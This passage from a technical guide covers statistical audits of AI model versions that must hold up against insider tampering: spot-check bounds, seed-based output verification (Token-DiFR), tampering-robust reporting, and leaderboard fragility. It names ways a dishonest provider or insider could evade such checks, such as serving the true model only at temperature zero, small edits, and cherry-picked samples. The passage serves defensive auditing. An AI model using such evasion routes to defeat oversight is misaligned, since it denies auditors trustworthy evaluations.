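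(1,700/2,000) × (1,699/1,999) × … × ((1,701 − K)/(2,001 − K)).

For K = 29, this is 0.87%. If all 300 outputs pass, the auditor can say with 99% confidence that at most 28 of the 2,000 are altered. A simpler formula, (1 − K/2,000)³⁰⁰, treats the checks as independent draws and gives a slightly more cautious limit of about 1.5%, or 31 outputs.

The auditor can now set r to 31, run the corrected test at the 4% level, and report a difference only if all 300 outputs passed. When the versions are the same, the total false-alarm rate is at most 5%:

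1. If at most 31 outputs are altered, a report means that the clean outputs would have passed the ordinary test's threshold. This has probability at most 4%.
2. If more than 31 are altered, the check misses them all with probability below 1%.
3. The two probabilities add up to at most 5%, even if the tamperer read all the outputs before deciding how many to alter.

Using 31 instead of 28 preserves the guarantee even if the check misses one altered output in ten, provided the misses are independent.

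The auditor must choose the 300 only after everyone has submitted their outputs and scores, since anyone who knew the selection could tamper with the rest. The auditor also can't keep collecting new batches until one passes, because each attempt can add as much as five percentage points to the total chance of a false alarm. To allow two attempts, the auditor has to halve the error rates for each.

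A budget of 31 makes the test much less sensitive. With 1,000 outputs per version, the smallest rise from 10% that the test detects 80% of the time is 10.3 percentage points. Verifying about 390 outputs would lower the budget to 20 and the smallest detectable rise to 8.0 points. Verifying about 680 would lower the budget to 10 and the rise to 5.9 points.

### Can the auditor verify an output by regenerating it?

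An auditor can easily check a score from an automatic scorer by running the scorer again. Checking the model's text is harder, because running the prompt again will usually give a different answer. Having the model always pick the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't fully solve this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times this way and gave 80 different answers. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result and change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

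Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, allows for these small differences. It needs the random seed, a number that determines all the random choices during generation.

1. For each token, the model gives every candidate a score. The sampler adds random noise set by the seed and picks the candidate with the highest total.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the submitted answer through a trusted copy of the model and adds the same noise.
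3. At each position, the verifier subtracts the submitted token's total from the highest total. The gap is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token.
4. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original models from versions compressed to 4 bits.

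The researchers also tested answers generated with the wrong seed, which are similar to what an insider might submit. An insider who wants an unsafe answer could sample the correct model many times and keep the worst result. The text would be plausible for the model but wouldn't match the seed. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect deviations this large. A one-line refusal may be too short, and a few edited words in a long answer could change the average too little to detect.

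Token-DiFR needed thousands of tokens to detect subtler faults. Karvonen and colleagues point out that at that scale it verifies a batch as a whole, not each answer in it. A spot check has to identify individual altered outputs, so it can use Token-DiFR only for forgeries that stand out within one answer.

Often an auditor can't use the method, because it requires the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure. A regulator who can reach a model only through an API would need the provider to do the checking. At temperature zero no seed is needed, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for those requests. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a smaller model drafts the text.

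Without a seed, the verifier can still measure how probable the text is under the model. For some faults, including compression, this takes about five to ten times as much data as checking with the seed, and a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. It also can't detect an insider who picked an answer from many genuine samples.

Human ratings can't be regenerated either. A second person who disagrees with a rating may simply have an honest difference of opinion. The auditor can compare the ratings with copies saved when the raters submitted them, which would reveal later edits but not dishonest raters.

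### Reporting how much tampering could explain the result

An auditor who has no reliable limit can calculate

r* = (observed statistic − permutation threshold) / (2Δ).

Schrab and Kim's corrected test reports a difference for every budget below r*, so the auditor can state that either the versions differ or at least r* outputs were altered.

In the running example, suppose 100 of the old version's 1,000 outputs are unsafe and 200 of the new version's, so the observed difference is 0.10. With 300 unsafe outputs in the pool, the permutation threshold is 0.026, and Δ is 0.001. So

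r* = (0.10 − 0.026)/0.002 = 37.

The auditor can write: "At 95% confidence, either the two versions behave differently on these prompts or someone altered at least 37 of the 2,000 outputs."

The auditor can make this statement without choosing a budget in advance. Let T₀ be the observed statistic, q the threshold, and K the true number of altered outputs, which the auditor doesn't know. When the versions are the same, the report is wrong only if K < r*.

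1. If K < r*, then T₀ > q + 2KΔ, by the definition of r*.
2. The corrected test with a budget of exactly K would then report a difference. By the earlier proof, the ordinary test would have reported one on the clean outputs.
3. This has probability at most α.

The report is therefore wrong with probability at most α, whatever K is and however the tamperer chose it. An error at any budget requires the same event, a false alarm on the clean outputs, so the auditor can consider all possible budgets at once without raising this bound.

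An auditor who reports r* leaves readers to judge how much tampering is plausible. A reader who is sure that no more than 20 outputs could have been altered can conclude that the versions differ, but one who thinks an insider had access to 50 can't.

The number r* does not estimate how many outputs were altered. If the versions were identical, an insider would typically have to turn about 100 safe answers unsafe to create a difference of 0.10. The reported number is lower because it allows for chance and for the most harmful alterations. For a comparison of unsafe rates, the sharper threshold derived earlier lets the auditor report 71 instead of 37.

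The auditor can also combine r* with a spot check. At the 4% level, the permutation threshold is 0.028 and r* is 36. If 300 verified outputs all pass, the limit of 31 is below r*, which rules out tampering as the explanation. The auditor can then report a difference with a total false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

### How fragile are model rankings by comparison?

Related studies of leaderboards examine how few votes someone would have to remove to change the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the result mentioned earlier, that removing two votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In those two votes, a leading GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

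Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. They applied this method to several leaderboards.

| Leaderboard, rated by people | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
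| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench holds up better because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions.

In the running example, an r* of 37 is 1.9% of the outputs. This percentage is hundreds of times the one for Chatbot Arena, but the two measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much more robust the audit is. A ranking changes as soon as one model's score passes another's, even if the two were practically tied. The r* calculation starts from a statistically significant difference and measures how much tampering could account for the part above the threshold.

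*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) comes closer to an audit because it also counts the changes needed to put the lower-ranked model above the other with no overlap between their 95% confidence intervals. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as just swapping the two models' ranks. For one pair in the middle of the Chatbot Arena ranking, it took 19 removed votes instead of 2, or 12 reversed votes instead of 1. Those 19 votes are only 0.03% of the data, so requiring significance helps but doesn't make a large leaderboard safe.

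These counts are also upper bounds on the minimum number of changes needed, whereas r* is a lower bound. A search that finds 19 votes proves that 19 are enough, but a better search might find fewer. For example, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove 179 votes to change the top model on Webdev Arena, while Huang and colleagues needed only 18, although how they treated ties may explain some of the difference. Changing fewer than r* outputs can't make the audit's result insignificant, because each change closes the gap between the statistic and the threshold by at most 2Δ. An auditor could report both r* and the count from a search, since the true minimum lies between them.

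### Testing many metrics on the same outputs

An audit may score each output for toxicity, bias, false statements and dozens of other properties. Testing each property at the 5% significance level would produce many false alarms, so researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of M tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × 10%/M, and reports the first i results. If the p-values are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the reported results, at or below 10%.

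Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, showed that altering a few p-values can break this guarantee. The limit i × 10%/M rises with the number of results reported, so a forged small p-value adds one false result and also makes it easier for others to pass. The researchers simulated 1,000 tests, 100 of which had a real effect, and let a tamperer who knew which tests these were alter some of the p-values.

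| P-values altered | False discovery rate, weak effects | False discovery rate, stronger effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 91% | 72% |

The weak effects shifted the test statistic by one standard deviation and the stronger ones by two. When effects are weak, the procedure usually reports few or no discoveries, so one forged result can make up most of what it reports. In an experiment on real credit card transactions, where the procedure had to find 100 frauds among 1,000 payments, altering one p-value barely changed the false discovery rate, but altering ten raised it from 9% to 23%.

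Chen and colleagues count altered p-values, but an auditor sets the budget in altered outputs. One forged answer can be toxic, biased and false at once, so 20 forged answers could alter more than 20 p-values and even distort every test in the audit.

The corrected test can handle this, because its p-value is never smaller than the one from the clean outputs. Let U₀, U₁, …, U_B again be the statistics from the clean outputs. If Uᵢ ≥ U₀ for some shuffle i, then Tᵢ ≥ Uᵢ − rΔ ≥ U₀ − rΔ ≥ T₀ − 2rΔ, so the corrected p-value counts that shuffle too. This holds for all metrics at once, with the same r and each metric's own Δ.

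If the auditor reports a metric only when its corrected p-value is at most 5%/M, the chance of even one false report is at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is harder to protect against tampering. Larger p-values shorten the list of reported results, but the shorter list may contain a larger share of false ones. Tampering can also make the p-values depend on one another in ways the procedure's guarantee doesn't cover. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. It divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, which is about 4.5 for 50 metrics.

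The auditor can also report r* for each metric, with the permutation threshold set at the 5%/M level. With 50 metrics, the threshold in the running example rises from 0.026 to 0.050, and r* for a difference of 0.10 falls from 37 to 25. The probability that all 50 statements are correct is then at least 95%, even if the same altered outputs affected every metric.
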